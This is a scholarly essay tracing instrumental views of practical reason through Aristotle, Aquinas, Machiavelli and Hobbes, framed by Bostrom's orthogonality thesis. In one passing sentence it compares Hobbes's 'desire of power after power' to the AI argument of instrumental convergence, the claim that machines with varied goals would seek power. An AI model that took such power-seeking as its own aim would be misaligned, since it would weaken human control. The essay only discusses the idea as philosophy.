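# Instrumental conceptions of practical reason from Machiavelli to Kant, and what the orthogonality thesis owes them

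## Practical wisdom and cleverness before Machiavelli

Practical reason is the capacity to decide by reasoning what to do, as opposed to what to believe. On an instrumental conception, people get their ends from desire, habit or somewhere else, and reason works out how to reach them. Several European philosophers moved towards this conception or argued with it between 1513, when the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli was at work on *The Prince*, and the 1790s, when Immanuel Kant published his last works on ethics and politics. The main ones are Machiavelli, Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and Kant. They disagreed about whether reason can also set ends, as Kant thought it could, but all four described a practical intelligence that can serve bad ends as well as good ones.

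In recent writing on artificial intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a similar idea the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. It is hard to say how much this thesis owes to the earlier writers, and how much it merely resembles their views, without first separating several claims that people tend to confuse.

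The early modern writers departed from the view of Aristotle (384–322 BC) that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The theologian Thomas Aquinas adapted Aristotle's account for Christian readers in the thirteenth century. Aristotle had already recognized that a villain can be skilled at achieving his ends, and he called this skill cleverness (<i>deinotēs</i>).

### Means and final ends

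In the opening chapter of his ethics, Aristotle observes that different arts have different ends. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel, and strategy at victory. Many such ends serve further ones. People want bridles for riding, for example, and a general wants cavalry to win. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to anything else.

A skilled burglar planning a theft wants the back window unlatched so that she can get in, wants to get in for the silver, and wants the silver for the money. She wants the money for an idle life at other people's expense, and only that life is a final end, which she wants for its own sake. If the silver turns out to be only silver-plated, she has made a mistake about means. Most of the disagreement from Aristotle to Kant is about a different kind of question, whether she could also be mistaken about the idle life.

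### Aristotle's clever villain

Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* deals with the virtues of the intellect. One of them is practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of deliberating well towards good ends. Aristotle defines it as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings, and gives the statesman Pericles as an example of someone who has it. Because the capacity must be true, practical wisdom is an achievement, as knowledge is, and nobody can have it while being wrong about what is good. Aristotle distinguishes it from a craft by comparing deliberate and accidental errors. The person who errs on purpose is better than the one who errs by accident in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom. For example, a doctor who deliberately poisons a patient may be very good at medicine, but the deliberate error counts against the doctor's practical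 wisdom more than an accidental one would.

Aristotle then sets aside the goodness of the end and isolates the skill that remains. This is cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to do whatever leads to one's chosen target, and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but if the target is base it is *panourgia*, which W. D. Ross translated as "mere smartness" and another English version, *The Intellectual Virtues*, translates more clearly as "the power of the villain". Piñeros Glasscock (2019) points out in *Reason in Action in Aristotle* that Greeks commonly used *deinotes* of people who got their way by deceit, and that Aristotle removes this suggestion, keeping *panourgia* for the bad form. Piñeros Glasscock also argues that cleverness is an ability to carry things out, whereas most readers have taken it to be mainly an ability to plan.

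Aristotle argues that practical wisdom requires cleverness, but that cleverness is not enough for it. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise of the form "the end, or what is best, is such and such", and the reasoning has the same form whatever the end is. But only a good person sees the right end, because wickedness distorts our view of it. Since practical wisdom involves seeing the end rightly, no one can be practically wise without being good.

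In an earlier chapter, Aristotle considers a bad man who calculates well and gets what he set out to get. Aristotle says the man has deliberated correctly in a way, yet "he will have got for himself a great evil." So the man is wrong about something, and his error harms him. This is a substantive claim about villains, which answers the objection that Aristotle excludes them from practical wisdom merely by defining it as cleverness with good ends. A later writer must deny or set aside this claim to hold that the villain's intelligence has no fault.

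Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, traces the fault in clever people with worthless ends to the training of their passions. They reason normally, but they learned to love the wrong things. On this reading, more cleverness would not cure them. Aristotle's comparison in book VII, *States of Character Other Than Virtue and Vice*, fits this well. He compares a person without self-control to a city that passes good laws and ignores them, and a wicked person to a city that follows its wicked laws. In the same chapter, he says that a clever person may lack self-control but a practically wise one cannot, since practical wisdom includes being able to do what one knows one should.

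Some scholars go further and attribute to Aristotle the view, which they call Humean, that reason plays no part in setting ends. Their main evidence is his remark that virtue makes the goal right and practical wisdom the things towards it. Jessica Moss, in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), takes the remark literally and argues that character, which belongs to the non-rational part of the soul, supplies the goal. Most interpreters disagree. Kraut notes that Aristotle gives a reasoned defence of his conception of happiness, and that working towards an end is often not a search for means. Someone who wants to settle a quarrel justly, for example, has to work out what a just settlement would be. Piñeros Glasscock adds that virtue and practical wisdom can have distinctive tasks without having exclusive ones, and that full virtue, unlike a naturally good disposition, itself depends on practical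 wisdom. This last point seems the strongest. Aristotle compares natural virtue without reason to a powerful body that moves without sight and stumbles badly, so reason has already helped to form the character that sets the goal. But even if Moss is right, the villain lacks practical wisdom, because his goal is wrong.

### Aquinas and the prudent robber

Aquinas uses *prudentia* for *phronesis*, so prudence in his sense is a virtue. Ordinary speech and the Bible use the word more loosely. In Luke's Gospel, for example, the children of this world are more prudent in their generation than the children of light. Aquinas therefore asks in the *Summa Theologiae* whether sinners can have prudence, and he answers by distinguishing three uses of the word. A robber who devises fitting ways of robbing has false prudence. People may call him prudent by analogy, because he arranges things well for his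 end, but that end only looks good. A sailor or a merchant who manages his affairs well has true but imperfect prudence, because his end is good but is not the end of human life as a whole. Aquinas also counts as imperfect the prudence of someone who deliberates and judges well about life as a whole but fails to act on it. Perfect prudence deliberates, judges and commands rightly for the good of a whole life, and no sinner has it. Sinners can, however, have what Aristotle calls cleverness, since it may serve good or evil.

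In *Question 55. Vices opposed to prudence by way of resemblance* Aquinas distinguishes counterfeits of prudence that have the wrong end from those that use the wrong means. "Prudence of the flesh" treats bodily goods as the final end of life. Craftiness works by pretence, and Aquinas thinks this a sin even when the end is good. Guile is craftiness put into practice, in words or deeds, and fraud is more properly a matter of deeds. Aquinas is not entirely consistent about craftiness. In the article on sinners he treats *panourgia* as aiming only at evil and identifies it with false prudence. In Question 55 he cites the same chapter of Aristotle for craftiness, but distinguishes it from prudence of the flesh and allows it to have good ends. This second version is more useful because it covers foul means to a good end, which Aristotle's contrast between noble and base targets misses. Hobbes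 later used the name "craft" for a similar category, prudence in his own sense (foresight drawn from experience) combined with dishonest means.

Aquinas also says, in *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, that prudence does not appoint ends and only regulates means. He assigns the ends to another part of reason, so this is not an instrumental conception of practical reason, though it could pass for one out of context. Natural reason, which he calls *synderesis*, grasps the basic ends of human life much as the intellect grasps the first principles of a science, and prudence works out what follows from them in particular cases. The robber's end therefore conflicts with ends that reason itself supplies.

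True prudence was harder to distinguish from false prudence in rulers than in robbers. Alessandro Mulieri's *Machiavelli, Aristotle and the Scholastics* traces a more worldly line of thought through the same tradition. Aristotle allowed in the *Politics* that a good citizen of a bad state need not be a good man. Peter of Auvergne, who completed Aquinas's commentary on that work, argued that even a tyrant can be prudent, because degenerate constitutions also have ends. Mulieri connects this with Aquinas's imperfect prudence, which good and wicked people share. The connection is reasonable, but Peter went further than Aquinas, because the sailor in Aquinas's example at least has a good end, while the tyrant does not.

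The idea of a morally neutral practical skill was therefore not new by 1513. But Machiavelli, Hobbes and Hume declined to set above this skill a higher form of practical intelligence that is good by nature. Kant did set the moral law above it, but he did not think of morality as perfected prudence.

### Four claims about the burglar

At least four claims can hide behind the thought that practical intelligence will serve any end. The burglar helps to keep them apart.

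- The separability claim: great skill at reaching ends can exist together with bad or pointless ends. The burglar may be a superb planner and still want nothing better than an idle life at other people's expense.
- The motivation claim: belief or reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, because some desire is also needed. She may know that the house is empty and the window loose, and she will stay at home unless she wants something that breaking in would get her.
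- The ends claim: reason cannot show that a final end is mistaken. It can show her that the silver is plate, but not that the idle life is the wrong thing to want.
- The means-only claim, or instrumentalism: the only thing practical reason demands is fitting means to the ends one already has. If she forgets her gloves, she has failed as a reasoner. If she robs the house flawlessly, she has done everything that practical reason could ask.

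The means-only claim implies the ends claim. If practical reason requires only that the burglar's means suit her ends, then her final end violates no requirement of reason, and reason gives no ground for calling it mistaken. "Mistaken" here means "contrary to reason". Someone could hold that her end is in fact bad, and that reason can discover this but does not require her to care. That person could call her end mistaken, but only in another sense of the word.

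The ends claim does not entail the means-only claim. Suppose the burglar wants, for their own sakes, both to be famous for her thefts and never to come under suspicion. A philosopher might think that reason requires her to give up one of these ends, since she cannot have both, without thinking that reason can show either to be mistaken. That requirement concerns how ends fit together, so it goes beyond any requirement about means. A more thorough sceptic might doubt that practical reason requires anything, even taking suitable means, and would then accept the ends claim but reject the means-only claim.

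The motivation claim is about what moves people to act, while the ends claim and the means-only claim are about what reason can criticise or require. One can think both that nobody acts without desire and that reason can find fault with desires. Aristotle comes close to this combination. He writes that intellect by itself "moves nothing" unless it aims at an end, and he thinks that desires can be right or wrong. Whether he fully accepts the motivation claim is less clear, since he calls choice "desiderative reason", which leaves room for reasoning that is itself a kind of wanting. Deriving the ends claim from the motivation claim requires a further premise, such as that reason can criticise only what it could have produced unaided. There is no entailment in the other direction either. It would be odd psychology, but not contradictory, to think that a bare belief sometimes moves the burglar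 to act and that reason still demands only fitting means.

The separability claim is about what can exist together and implies nothing about what reason requires. It does not follow from the means-only claim. Everyone who becomes good enough at planning might also come to care about other people, through some cause unrelated to reasoning. The means-only claim removes one reason to expect this, that better reasoners would see that their ends were mistaken, but it does not rule it out. One can also accept separability while rejecting all the other claims, as Kant did. He denied both that reason needs a prior desire to move us and that it is confined to means, yet, as Nelson (2004) recounts in *Moral and Political Prudence in Kant*, he thought that even a nation of devils could set up a well-ordered state, provided they were prudent.

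## Machiavelli's virtù and the ruler who must know how not to be good

Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* at the end of 1513, in forced retirement. He had served the republic of Florence for fourteen years as an official and diplomat. When the Medici family retook the city in 1512, they dismissed him, and early the next year they imprisoned and tortured him on a mistaken suspicion of conspiracy. He hoped that a short book of advice on ruling would win him a new post. Writers had been giving European rulers such books for centuries, and most told them that the way to succeed was to be morally good.

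### The advice books and the case against them

Writers in this genre, the "mirror for princes", held that a ruler had to be pious and practise the ordinary virtues if he wanted to reign long and peacefully and pass the throne to his heirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli* summarises their view as the belief that rulers "did well when they did good". Mulieri cites the medieval theologian Giles of Rome, who wrote that a prudent king must also be good and just. He also cites Giovanni Pontano, a fifteenth-century humanist who wanted a generous and merciful prince who used no violence and always kept his word, though even Pontano saw some use in honest dissimulation. Kahn (1986), in *Virtù and the Example of Agathocles in Machiavelli's Prince*, connects the humanists' confidence with Cicero's teaching that what is honourable and what is useful never really conflict.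 If Cicero is right, a wicked ruler also misjudges his own interests, much as Aristotle thought.

Machiavelli announces his break with all this in chapter 15. He complains that many writers have imagined states that nobody has seen, and warns that "how one lives is so far distant from how one ought to live" that a ruler who looks only to the ideal will ruin himself (W. K. Marriott's translation, on Project Gutenberg). His argument runs through chapter 18 and has four steps.

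1. A ruler's end is to keep his state.
2. Most of the people he deals with are not good. They are ungrateful and cowardly, and they break their word when it suits them.
3. Anyone who acts well on every occasion, among so many who do not, comes to ruin.
4. So a ruler who means to keep his state must learn how not to be good, and must use this knowledge or leave it unused as necessity requires.

The conclusion is more limited than Machiavelli's reputation suggests. It holds only for someone who has the end in step 1, and Machiavelli says that his advice on breaking promises would not stand if people were entirely good. He also tells the ruler to keep to the good when he can, so the ruler needs both the ability not to be good and the judgement to know when to use it.

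Step 3 is the weakest. Machiavelli supports it with examples, but some of them count against it. In his review of the Roman emperors in chapter 19, Marcus Aurelius, who was humane and just, lived and died honoured. Pertinax and Alexander Severus were also decent men, and soldiers killed them both. Machiavelli explains that Marcus could be good safely because he had inherited the throne and owed it to nobody. The argument therefore applies mainly to new rulers with insecure positions. A ruler who breaks his word may also soon find that nobody trusts him. Machiavelli answers that people are so simple that a deceiver will always find someone to deceive. He cites Pope Alexander VI, who did little but deceive people and always succeeded, but one pope's good luck is weak evidence for such a general rule.

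Some of Machiavelli's arguments in these chapters concern what generosity and mercy really require. In chapter 16 he argues that a lavish ruler soon runs out of money, taxes his people heavily and makes them hate him. A stingy ruler can leave his subjects' property alone, and so is generous to the many from whom he takes nothing. In chapter 17 he says that Cesare Borgia, Alexander's son, was more merciful in pacifying the Romagna by cruelty than the Florentines were in letting factions destroy Pistoia to avoid looking cruel. A moralist could accept both points, since they are compatible with the old view that virtue leads to success.

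In chapter 18 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli advises the ruler to break a promise when keeping it would hurt him and the reasons for making it have gone. He does not pretend that this is a deeper kind of honesty. He says that having the virtues and always acting on them is harmful, while appearing to have them is useful. Kant later replied to this sort of political cunning by insisting that politics must give way to right, whereas Machiavelli claims only that a ruler who always gives way will lose his state.

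### Virtù, fortune and the lesser evil

Machiavelli calls the qualities a successful ruler needs virtù. The word comes from the Latin *vir*, a man, and can often be translated as "virtue", but it covers the abilities by which someone wins and keeps power, such as courage, energy, foresight and military skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out a flexible disposition, the capacity to move between good and evil conduct as circumstances demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Niccolò Machiavelli* adds self-discipline, since Machiavelli repeatedly tells princes to leave their subjects' property and women alone, but neither quality makes virtù a moral virtue.

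Machiavelli opposes virtù to fortune, which in chapter 25 he calls the arbiter of about half of what we do. He compares fortune to a river that floods the plain. Nobody can stop the flood once it comes, but people can build dykes and canals in dry weather, and virtù includes this kind of preparation. Ideally a ruler would also change his methods as the world changed, but hardly any ruler can. A cautious man prospers while the times favour caution and fails when they change, because he cannot go against his nature or give up a method that has always worked for him. Pope Julius II marched on Bologna before the other powers had agreed to it, and succeeded because boldness suited the moment. Machiavelli thinks Julius would have come to ruin if he had lived to see a time that called for caution.

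Machiavelli wavers over whether virtù guarantees success, as Kahn points out. In chapter 7 he offers Cesare Borgia as the best model for a new prince, although Borgia lost nearly everything when his father died and he himself fell gravely ill. Machiavelli first blames fortune for this, not Borgia, but at the end of the chapter he faults Borgia for letting Julius, whom Borgia had injured, become pope. The first verdict is more interesting for the history of practical reason because it separates the quality of a plan from its result.

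Chapter 18 contains the best-known image of this skill. Machiavelli says that people can fight by law or by force, and that since law is often not enough, a prince must know how to act like a beast as well as a man. He should imitate both the lion, who frightens off wolves, and the fox, who recognizes traps. Machiavelli takes the contrast between law and force from Cicero, but Cicero condemned both the lion's force and the fox's fraud, and thought fraud the more hateful. Machiavelli's example of someone who could play both animals is the emperor Septimius Severus, who had two rivals, Niger in Asia and Albinus in the west. Severus kept Albinus quiet by offering to share the empire and sending him the title of Caesar, while he defeated and killed Niger. Then he accused Albinus of plotting against him, hunted him down in France and killed him.

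Prudence, in Machiavelli's sense, is the judgement that guides such choices. He writes in chapter 21 that no government can ever find a perfectly safe course, because in avoiding one trouble we run into another, and that prudence consists in telling troubles apart and taking "the lesser evil". A person can compare bad options under uncertainty in this way without being good. Mulieri finds a more traditional, moral prudence elsewhere in Machiavelli's writings, but argues that Machiavelli gave it no weight in politics. Kahn says that Machiavelli turned prudence into mere cleverness, as the humanists had always feared would happen. In Aristotle's terms, Machiavelli's prudence requires *deinotes* (cleverness) but not *phronesis* (practical wisdom).

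### Agathocles and Romulus

Much of *The Prince* concerns bad means of keeping a state, which is not obviously a bad end. Supporting the separability claim requires a case in which the end is bad too. The most promising candidate is Agathocles of Syracuse, the main example in chapter 8, on men who became princes through crime.

Agathocles, the son of a potter, rose through the ranks to command the Syracusan army. One morning he called the people and the senate together as if to discuss public business, and at a signal his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens. The Carthaginians later defeated him twice and besieged Syracuse. He left part of his army to defend the city, attacked Africa with the rest, and forced the Carthaginians to come to terms. He then lived securely for many years, and his own citizens never conspired against him.

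Machiavelli describes Agathocles inconsistently. In the Italian, he credits him with virtù three times within a few sentences, for his mind and body, for his career as a whole, and for his handling of danger. But he also writes that killing fellow citizens and betraying friends cannot be called virtù, that such methods can win power "but not glory", and that Agathocles owed what he achieved neither to fortune nor to virtù. English readers may miss the inconsistency because Marriott translates virtù variously as "ability", "genius", "courage" and "talent". Another translation has "it cannot be called virtue", which sounds like a plain moral judgement.

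Kahn reviews several scholarly attempts to remove the contradiction. Russell Price thinks Agathocles had the virtù of a soldier but not that of a statesman, and that the way he seized power disgraced him for good. Kahn replies that Cesare Borgia also used trickery and violence to secure his power, yet Machiavelli recommends him. Claude Lefort suggests that virtù is compatible with crime but distinct from it, that it needs glory, and that a ruler who cares about glory will restrain himself and look after his people. Kahn instead thinks virtù cannot be identified with any kind of act, because what counts as virtù depends on the situation. On this reading, Machiavelli condemns Agathocles to test whether his readers think like subjects, who take comfort from the condemnation, or like princes, who see that they might one day need to act as he did.

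John McCormick goes further and reads Agathocles as a hidden model, an interpretation that *El Agatocles de Maquiavelo, tres versiones* (Tavera Villegas, 2024) discusses alongside Kahn's. The citizens Agathocles killed were the rich, and in chapter 9 Machiavelli says that the great want to oppress the people, while the people want only not to be oppressed. In the same chapter he praises Nabis of Sparta, who, according to ancient historians, also killed and exiled the rich. The comparison is instructive, but McCormick's reading requires Machiavelli to mean the opposite of what he says about Agathocles's "infinite wickedness".

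Romulus looks at first like a similar case. He killed his brother Remus and consented to the death of Titus Tatius, who shared his throne. In *Founding a Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli says that the result should excuse such a man even when the act accuses him. He argues that a new state needs a single founder, and that blame belongs to those who use violence to destroy, not to those who use it for good purposes. As evidence of Romulus's purposes, he points out that Romulus at once set up a senate and consulted it, keeping for himself only the command of the army in war and the power to convene the senate. When the Romans later expelled their kings, they had to change little except to replace the king with two yearly consuls.

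Romulus has an excuse and Agathocles apparently has none, but virtù itself does not require good ends, since Machiavelli says repeatedly that Agathocles had it. He also attributes Severus's success to his great virtù, though Severus oppressed the people to please his soldiers and had no visible purpose beyond ruling. Of Oliverotto of Fermo, who murdered the uncle who had brought him up, Machiavelli says that the mercenary captain Vitellozzo had been his teacher in virtù and in wickedness. He would hardly name the two together if wickedness excluded virtù.

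Glory is a better candidate for a limit, since Machiavelli says that Agathocles missed it. Raimondi, in *Agatocle*, ties glory to founding a constitution that outlives its founders and keeps expanding, which Romulus did and Agathocles did not. This explains why Machiavelli will not celebrate Agathocles among the most excellent men. But glory seems to limit Machiavelli's praise for a ruler more than the ruler's abilities. In chapter 25 Machiavelli says that everyone pursues glory and riches, so Agathocles, who got power without glory, may have fallen short of one of his own ends. That would be a failure of means, and would not support the idea that skill depends on goodness.

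The awkward sentence in chapter 8 most likely means that murdering one's fellow citizens does not count as an exercise of virtù, although a murderer may have plenty of it. This does not quite fit the later remark that Agathocles owed his success to neither fortune nor virtù, and Machiavelli may not have made up his mind. At the end of the chapter, he says Agathocles lasted when other cruel rulers fell because he committed his cruelties all at once, for his own security, and did not keep adding to them. Machiavelli calls this cruelty well used, "if of evil it is possible to speak well". He judges it entirely by its effects on the ruler's position, but still calls it evil.

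### Four ways of reading Machiavelli

Sayer (2013), in *Machiavelli on the Art of the State and the True Way*, compares the three most influential interpretations of the last century. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce argued in 1925 that Machiavelli had discovered the autonomy of politics, which has its own laws that nobody can drive out of the world "with holy water". Croce thought that Machiavelli valued morality and made this discovery with bitterness. This reading explains well why Machiavelli still calls broken promises and cruelty bad but, when he gives advice, asks whether they work. If Croce is right, the separability claim follows almost at once, because a ruler can meet the standards of politics while failing those of morality. Sayer objects that Croce divides politics from morality too sharply, since Machiavelli's politics is full of praise and blame, honour and glory. The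 objection is fair, but the separability claim requires only that political skill and goodness can occur separately, not that they always do.

Leo Strauss, a German-American political philosopher, wrote in 1958 that he was inclined to the old-fashioned opinion that Machiavelli was a teacher of evil. Much in Machiavelli supports this. He advises a conqueror to wipe out the previous prince's family. In the *Discourses*, usually known for its republicanism, he also tells tyrants how to protect themselves from leading citizens. He presents Agathocles and Oliverotto as sufficient examples for anyone who has to follow them. Strauss's full view was more complicated, and Sayer notes that he called this opinion a simple one from which a careful reader should ascend. But even the simple opinion presupposes separability, because a teacher of evil has nothing to teach if his lessons work only for good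 people. Strauss also held that Machiavelli brought to light no important political phenomenon that the ancients had not fully known. Aristotle had indeed described the clever villain, though he did not write a handbook for him.

Isaiah Berlin replied to Croce in 1972 that Machiavelli was choosing a pagan morality, whose highest end is a strong, secure and vigorous society, over Christian morality. Berlin reasoned that an end people pursue for its own sake, as the ultimate one, is by definition a moral end. His reading fits Romulus very well, and it explains why Machiavelli gives his harshest advice without visible distress. Sayer answers that both Machiavelli and the ancients recognized moral standards beyond the good of the city, by which one could judge the city's own conduct.

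Berlin's interpretation supports the separability claim least. By pagan standards Romulus is a good man pursuing a good end, so his skill does not serve evil. Agathocles is still a problem for this view, since Machiavelli condemns him but admires his ability. Berlin also concluded from reading Machiavelli that ultimate ends can conflict with no rational way to decide between them. This conclusion is close to the ends claim, but Machiavelli never states it.

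Other readers think that the moral conflict in Machiavelli is real and lasting. On their reading, what Romulus did was still wrong even though the result excuses him, because nobody needs an excuse for doing right. The American philosopher Michael Walzer made this point in his 1973 article on "dirty hands", the problem of politicians who must do wrong to govern well. Walzer argued that, for Machiavelli, we judge by results whether cruelty was well used, but we know in some other way that cruelty is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Quentin Skinner's milder view that Machiavelli prefers moral conduct, other things being equal, and allows vice only as a last resort. Sayer agrees that Machiavelli esteems the moral virtues but thinks that necessity settles the conflict, because virtue and honour are impossible without a secure state.

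The conflict reading makes the best sense of Machiavelli's language of accusation and excuse, though he says almost nothing about how a ruler should feel afterwards. On this reading, the skilled ruler knows that what he does is evil. This is a problem for Aristotle, who thought that wickedness distorts our view of the end. But if the ruler's end is the common good, he is closer to Aquinas's crafty man than to the prudent robber. He shows that skill can exist without good means, but we need Agathocles or Severus to show that it doesn't require good ends either.

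Machiavelli had no theory of how reason works or what moves people to act, so his text does not settle whether he held the other three claims, and calling him an instrumentalist about practical reason gives him a view on a matter he did not discuss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear what he meant by "reason", and that the word "philosophy" appears in neither *The Prince* nor the *Discourses*. In a letter of August 1513 that Mulieri discusses, Machiavelli says that he wants to follow no authority but reason, by which he seems to mean careful thought about what has been, what is and what could be. He has many opinions about motives. He says, for example, that fear holds people more reliably than love, and that they forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of an inheritance. But he never considers whether a belief could move someone without any desire.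 He also criticizes ends when he blames those who use violence to destroy, but he does not say whether that criticism comes from reason.

### Mixed prudence and reason of state

Machiavelli horrified many early readers. The English churchman Reginald Pole wrote in 1539 that Satan would leave his son the same instructions as Machiavelli's, and according to Sayer the Roman Church put Machiavelli's writings on its Index of forbidden books in 1557. But governments still had to deal with dishonest rivals, and two books published in 1589 offered rulers a more respectable version of his advice.

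The Flemish scholar Justus Lipsius argued in his *Politica* that a prince may practise "mixed prudence", which is prudence with a little deceit in it. He wrote that wine is still wine with a little water added. He graded deceit by seriousness, recommending distrust and dissimulation, tolerating bribery and deception, and condemning treachery and injustice. He also required that any departure from virtue serve the good of the ruler and the kingdom. Aquinas had not allowed for craftiness, so Lipsius was giving up part of the older position to save the rest. His limits would rule out Severus's treatment of Albinus, and probably a good deal of what Machiavelli admired in Cesare Borgia.

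Giovanni Botero, an Italian priest and former Jesuit, complained in *The Reason of State* that people at the courts of Europe were citing Machiavelli as an authority and setting reason of state against the law of God. He wanted princes to consult their consciences and respect religion. Yet he defined reason of state as knowledge of the means suited to founding, preserving and extending a dominion, which a tyrant could have as easily as a good king. Because this definition does not restrict the ends that the knowledge may serve, Botero had to bring in conscience and religion to restrain it. He also conceded that in princes' deliberations, interest overrides every other consideration.

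## Hobbes on prudence, reasoning and desire

Botero defined reason of state as a knowledge of means, and Machiavelli admired the ability of murderers, but neither explained how this kind of intelligence works. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained it in *Leviathan* (1651) as part of a general theory of the mind. He wanted politics to have the certainty of geometry, so he began with the simplest thoughts and worked up through desire and deliberation to the reasons people have for living under a government. He gave separate accounts of prudence and reason, which later writers on "Hobbesian" rationality often treat as the same thing.

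### Trains of thought and prudence

Hobbes thinks that all thoughts begin in the senses. Objects press on the eyes and ears and set up motions in the body, which continue more faintly after the object has gone. Motions that once followed each other tend to do so again, so one thought brings back the next. Even wandering thoughts have this order. Hobbes recalls someone who asked, in a conversation about the English civil war, what a Roman penny was worth. The war had made the man think of how the king was handed over to his enemies, then of the betrayal of Christ, and then of the thirty pence that Judas received.

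A desire gives such a train of thought its direction. We think of what we want, then of something we have seen produce something similar, then of a means to that, and so on until we reach something in our own power. The burglar would think back from the idle life to the window and stop there, because she can deal with the window tonight. Hobbes says that animals also search for the causes of what they want, but that he had seen signs of the opposite search only in humans. In that search, we start with a thing and ask what we could do with it if we had it.

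For Hobbes, prudence is foresight based on remembered experience. Someone who has watched what happens to criminals sees a new crime and thinks of the officer, the prison, the judge and the gallows. He expects similar events to follow similar actions, and the more cases he has seen, the less often he is wrong. He can still make mistakes, because nobody can observe every circumstance that might matter. Hobbes adds that some year-old animals pursue their own good more prudently than a ten-year-old child does.

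Hobbes's prudent man needs only a good memory and plenty of experience of the matter at hand. He need not be right about what is good, as Aristotle's practically wise man must be.

### Reason as reckoning

Reason, unlike prudence, depends on language. In chapter 5 Hobbes defines it as reckoning, that is, adding and subtracting the consequences of general names. We add two names to make a statement, and add statements to make a syllogism. A man without language might study a triangle and find that its angles equal two right angles, but he would have to start again with a triangle of a different shape. Someone who has the word "triangle" can see that the result depends only on the straight sides and three angles, and conclude that it holds for all triangles.

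Hobbes calls the knowledge we get in this way science. He compares prudence to a natural talent for fighting, and science to the further knowledge of exactly where one can hit or be hit in every posture. He considers both useful, but only science infallible. Sorell, in *Appeals to Experience in Hobbes's Science of Politics*, quotes a passage from Hobbes's *De Corpore* that excludes prudence from philosophy because it is only expectation. Sorell also points out that Hobbes did not always keep to this ranking. To show that people naturally distrust each other, Hobbes relied on everyday experience, such as people barring their doors at night even where there are laws and penalties.

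Hobbes says in chapter 7 that reasoning of this kind never establishes absolutely that something is so, only that if one thing is so, then another is. A reasoner could prove that people who want peace must keep their agreements, but could not prove without any premises that they should want peace. This limit applies to every subject, including geometry, so it does not by itself settle the question about ends. If a definition could supply a starting point about ends, reasoning could go on from there, and some scholars think that Hobbes's definition of a law of nature does supply one.

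### Appetite, deliberation and the will

Hobbes says that small motions begin inside the body before we walk or speak. He calls them appetite or desire when they tend towards the thing that causes them, and aversion when they tend away from it. On his account, each person calls good whatever he desires and evil whatever he hates, since there is "nothing simply and absolutely so". A common standard has to come from a sovereign, or from an arbitrator whose decision people agree to accept. So when the burglar calls her idle life good, she is using the word as everyone else does, though Aristotle would have said that she was wrong.

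Hobbes defines deliberation as a series of alternating appetites and aversions, and the will as the last of them, the one that leads directly to acting or not acting. A burglar, for example, thinks of the silver and wants to go in, hears a dog and wants to leave, then remembers that the dog is chained up and climbs through the window. On Hobbes's account, her will was the final appetite, and no separate faculty chose between her desires to enter and to leave. Animals go through similar series, so he concludes that they too deliberate and have wills. He rejects the scholastic definition of the will as a rational appetite because it would mean that nobody could voluntarily act against reason.

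Desire is therefore part of every voluntary act, which is most of what the motivation claim requires. But Hobbes also says that foresight raises appetites and aversions while we deliberate, so the thought of the dog may have produced the burglar's fear by itself. A defender of the motivation claim would reply that the thought frightened her only because she already disliked being bitten. Hobbes gives this reply some support when he says that a few appetites, such as hunger, are inborn and that the rest come from experience of how things affect us or other people. He does not ask whether a belief could ever create a desire without relying on an earlier one.

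Hobbes does set one limit on what people can want. He says he cannot conceive of anyone taking pleasure in great harm to others without some further end. This claim about human psychology is doubtful, since some people do seem to enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and it does not make cruelty a mistake in reasoning.

### The desire for power

In chapter 10 Hobbes defines a person's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. This good can be of any kind and need only seem good. He counts strength, eloquence and prudence as natural powers. With their help, or by luck, people acquire riches, reputation and friends, which they can use to get more power. Honour depends on other people's opinion of one's power and has little to do with justice. Hobbes notes that the ancient Greeks praised the god Mercury for his thefts and saw no dishonour in piracy.

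In chapter 11 Hobbes explains why people keep wanting more power. He denies that there is any highest good such as "the old moral philosophers" described. Happiness in this life, which he calls felicity, is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, and someone with no desires left would be as good as dead. We therefore want to make sure that we can satisfy our future desires as well as our present ones. We may not know what we will want later, but power will probably help us get it. Because other people are competing with us, we cannot be sure of keeping the power we have without acquiring more. Hobbes concludes that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death.

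For Hobbes, a person with modest tastes has the same reason to want power as a greedy one. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a similar argument, called instrumental convergence, about machines with very different goals. But Hobbes states his conclusion too strongly. A few lines later he says that people who love ease or knowledge are inclined to obey a common ruler, and that those who love ease thereby give up the protection they might have won by their own efforts. So his argument shows that nearly everyone has a reason to want security, but gathering power is only one way to get it.

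Hobbes denies that there is a highest good, but people can still have final ends. A burglar may want idleness for its own sake this year and fame for its own sake the next. Without a highest good, however, Hobbes cannot judge both desires against a single end of human life, as Aristotle or Aquinas could have.

### A design in hand

Hobbes returns to prudence in chapter 8, *Of the Vertues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects*. For Hobbes, intellectual virtues are just abilities of mind that people praise and would like to have themselves, and people praise an ability only when it stands out by comparison. A man with "a designe in hand" thinks over many things and notices how they might serve that design or another one. People call him prudent if his observations are unusual enough.

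Hobbes places no restriction on the design. Earlier in the chapter he says that natural wit involves steady direction to "some approved end", which could suggest a moral test. But he does not say who must approve the end, and he soon drops the word and speaks only of "some End". By "approved" he most likely means that the thinker has settled on the end, because he contrasts steadiness with the defect of people who wander into digressions and forget what they were trying to say.

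He also rejects the idea that some kinds of prudence rank above others because of their ends. Governing a family and governing a kingdom are different sorts of business, he says, but they take the same degree of prudence, just as painting a small picture and a large one take the same degree of art. A plain farmer is more prudent about his own house than a privy counsellor is about another man's affairs. Aquinas had called a merchant's prudence imperfect because its end was limited, but for Hobbes a merchant who notices more than other merchants lacks nothing in prudence.

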